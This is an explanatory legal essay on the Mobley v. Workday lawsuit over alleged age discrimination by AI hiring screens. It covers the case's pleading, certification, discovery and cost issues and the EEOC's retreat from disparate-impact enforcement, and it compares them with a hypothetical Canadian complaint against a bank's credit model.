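The ruling makes it possible to challenge a shared tool by suing its vendor. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so suing them one at a time would be impractical. But the reasoning may not transfer to Canada. The Canadian Human Rights Act treats an agent's discriminatory act as the act of the organisation it works for, which would help Nadia hold the bank responsible for the vendor's model. The Act doesn't clearly make the vendor liable too, and the vendor could also argue that it is outside federal jurisdiction.

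### What replaced inside knowledge

Mobley knew as little about Workday's software as Nadia knows about her bank's credit model. At this stage, an American judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible, which takes more than a "sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law. The wording is similar to *Ennis*, where a "mere possibility" was not enough, but Ennis needed evidence to get past that stage, while Mobley needed only to allege facts.

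Lin treated Workday as the common factor in the rejections. She compared them to more than 100 qualified applicants like Mobley all being rejected by one employer. The 1:50 a.m. email suggested that the decision was automated. She connected the rejections to a protected characteristic using allegations about biased training data, research on similar algorithms and a hiring algorithm that Amazon had abandoned after it disadvantaged women.

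How much the rejections prove depends on how often applicants with similar qualifications succeed. Suppose they normally pass the first screening 5% of the time and the results are independent. The chance of 100 rejections in a row through bad luck alone is then about 0.6%. If they normally pass only 1% of the time, the chance is about 37%. Lin didn't have to settle this in 2024, because she was deciding only whether the claim could continue.

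Nadia would have more difficulty because she has only one refusal. Lin distinguished an earlier case against Uber, in which the claimant relied only on his own termination and the court called it "a single data point". Nadia's claim would be more plausible if several lenders using the same model had turned her down.

### Finding the other applicants

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley's case, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no success. American age discrimination law allows a collective action, a lawsuit that other people can choose to join. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied a recommendation.

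Lin reasoned that the main question, whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, was the same for all of them even if their qualifications differed. Workday said the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She answered that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She did not find that the system discriminated, and Workday could ask her to break up the group once there was more evidence.

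Workday then wanted to exclude from the case people assessed by HiredScore, a product it had acquired in 2024, but Lin included them. The plaintiffs wanted applicants to see a list of Workday's customers and pick out the employers they had applied to. According to HR Dive, Workday objected that this could affect its competitive position, and Lin accepted that disclosing the general list might be prejudicial.

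Her solution, set out in the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), was to give an outside administrator the list of employers that had used the AI features. Applicants would name the employers they remembered, and the administrator would check the names against the list. This let applicants benefit from the confidential list without seeing it. It would also be a sensible way for a Canadian tribunal to handle a vendor's customer list.

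Other parts of the plan were less generous to applicants. The plaintiffs had to pay for notices on social media, although a message through Workday's own platform would presumably have reached applicants more reliably. Anyone who joined had to allow their name to be shared with the employers they had applied to, which might deter someone still hoping to work there. More than 15,000 people joined, although they would also have to prove later that Workday's AI features had not recommended them.

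### What discovery has produced

The plaintiffs have no commission investigator, so they rely on discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence between the parties. Workday explained in written answers that a feature called Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". That made it harder for Workday to argue that its software did not assess applicants.

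The plaintiffs had less success obtaining Workday's bias tests. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the test data, code and results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, Beeler accepted that the tests had "probative value", but this did not override the privilege.

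The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet and by showing some test data to an outside auditor. They also complained that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Beeler rejected these arguments, and Lin upheld the ruling in June. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from a law firm that defends employers, recommends the ruling as a guide for other companies.

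A Canadian bank might try to protect its validation tests in the same way, since the Human Rights Tribunal can't admit privileged evidence. But Houston Harbaugh warns that relying on the tests' conclusions can forfeit the privilege, so the bank would take a risk if it used favourable results to justify its model. The firm also thinks Workday would probably have lost the privilege if it had prepared the tests for a regulator. Laws that require companies to test their systems and report the results may therefore give complainants more usable evidence than voluntary testing.

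Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' data on applicants, the equivalent of the bank's 2,000 logs in Nadia's case. Workday's contracts gave it no right to obtain the data from customers on demand, so in law it did not control the data. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed some of these customers, but several had told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. A commission that could compel evidence from both the vendor and its customers would help here, because neither could then send the investigator to the other.

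Beeler did order Workday to hand over the workforce reports it had filed with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. The reports may show whether Workday had reason to suspect a problem. But they are a poor substitute for applicants' results, since a report on who works at a company does not show whom the software marked down.

Some evidence may never have existed. When the plaintiffs asked for the demographic data used to evaluate the models for bias, Workday replied that there were none, and Judge Beeler accepted this in a discovery order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025). She also declined to rule on many requests about how Workday develops its products, because the parties disagreed about whether they had first tried to resolve those disputes themselves.

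### The fight over the group in late 2026

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the lawsuit into a class action. The proposed classes would cover race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the existing age group.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the 15,000 people who joined the case. Workday also says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each employer chooses whether to switch them on. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the discovery data do not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

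If that is right, it is a serious weakness in an age discrimination case that has lasted almost four years. The weakness doesn't show that the software is fair, because Workday's argument depends partly on data that the plaintiffs haven't been able to get. An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates, if the records contain them.

Workday also notes that people who joined the lawsuit described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join such a lawsuit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look similar even if the software made rejection more likely. A fair test would compare the success rates of all older and younger applicants at both groups of employers. Lin is due to hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

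### A commission with new priorities

While Mobley's lawsuit continued, the EEOC largely abandoned disparate impact, the legal theory on which the suit depends. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws that include disparate-impact liability, as quoted in National Law Review. In a memo on 15 September, the EEOC directed staff to close pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers who had filed them would receive notices of right to sue by 31 October, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Paretti's *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination* reports that the agency's leadership could approve limited exceptions.

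The policy is particularly damaging for AI complaints because a biased model usually does harm without anyone intending it. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the EEOC has also eliminated the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labour economists, who would be needed to analyse such a model. Even before the change, according to Seyfarth Shaw, the agency had not sued over an employer's use of AI, so complainants already relied on private lawsuits.

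The damage was limited because complainants could leave the agency stage and go to court. The executive order did not repeal the discrimination statutes, so Mobley could continue, and workers whose charges the EEOC closed could still sue. But those workers lost the free investigation and had 90 days to start a lawsuit. In October 2025, one of them sued the EEOC for closing her case.

The Canadian Commission could not easily do the same thing openly, because section 41 limits its reasons for refusing complaints and a court could overturn a blanket refusal to consider indirect discrimination. A quieter change would be harder to challenge. The Commission cut back its participation in new Tribunal cases in 2025 without an amendment to the Act. If it also began to demand stronger evidence before referring AI complaints, complainants could not bypass it, and the courts would usually defer to its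 judgment.

### The cost of going to court

Mobley paid $402 to file his lawsuit, a small part of the cost of a case that has needed lawyers, experts and a national advertising campaign. American courts, unlike the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, can order an employer that loses a discrimination case to pay the worker's legal fees, so some lawyers will take a strong case without payment in advance. But few would spend years on one rejected application, and a notice of right to sue is of little use to someone who can't find a lawyer within the 90 days allowed for filing.

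Having lawyers doesn't guarantee good representation. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in January 2026 Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a case of this size and said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel". A commission's lawyers can make mistakes too, but thousands of people who joined this lawsuit depend on a private team that most of them did not choose.

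Leaving the agency stage hasn't produced a quick answer either. By the hearing in March 2027, five years and nine months after Mobley filed his charge, no court will have decided whether Workday's software discriminates. An appeal could still end the age claims. Lin has ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, but two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held that only existing employees can. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends.

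If Lin breaks up the age group, its members would have to sue individually. At the fee Mobley paid, just filing 15,000 separate lawsuits would cost about $6 million, and each person would need evidence about the software used on their own applications. Most would presumably give up without a hearing.
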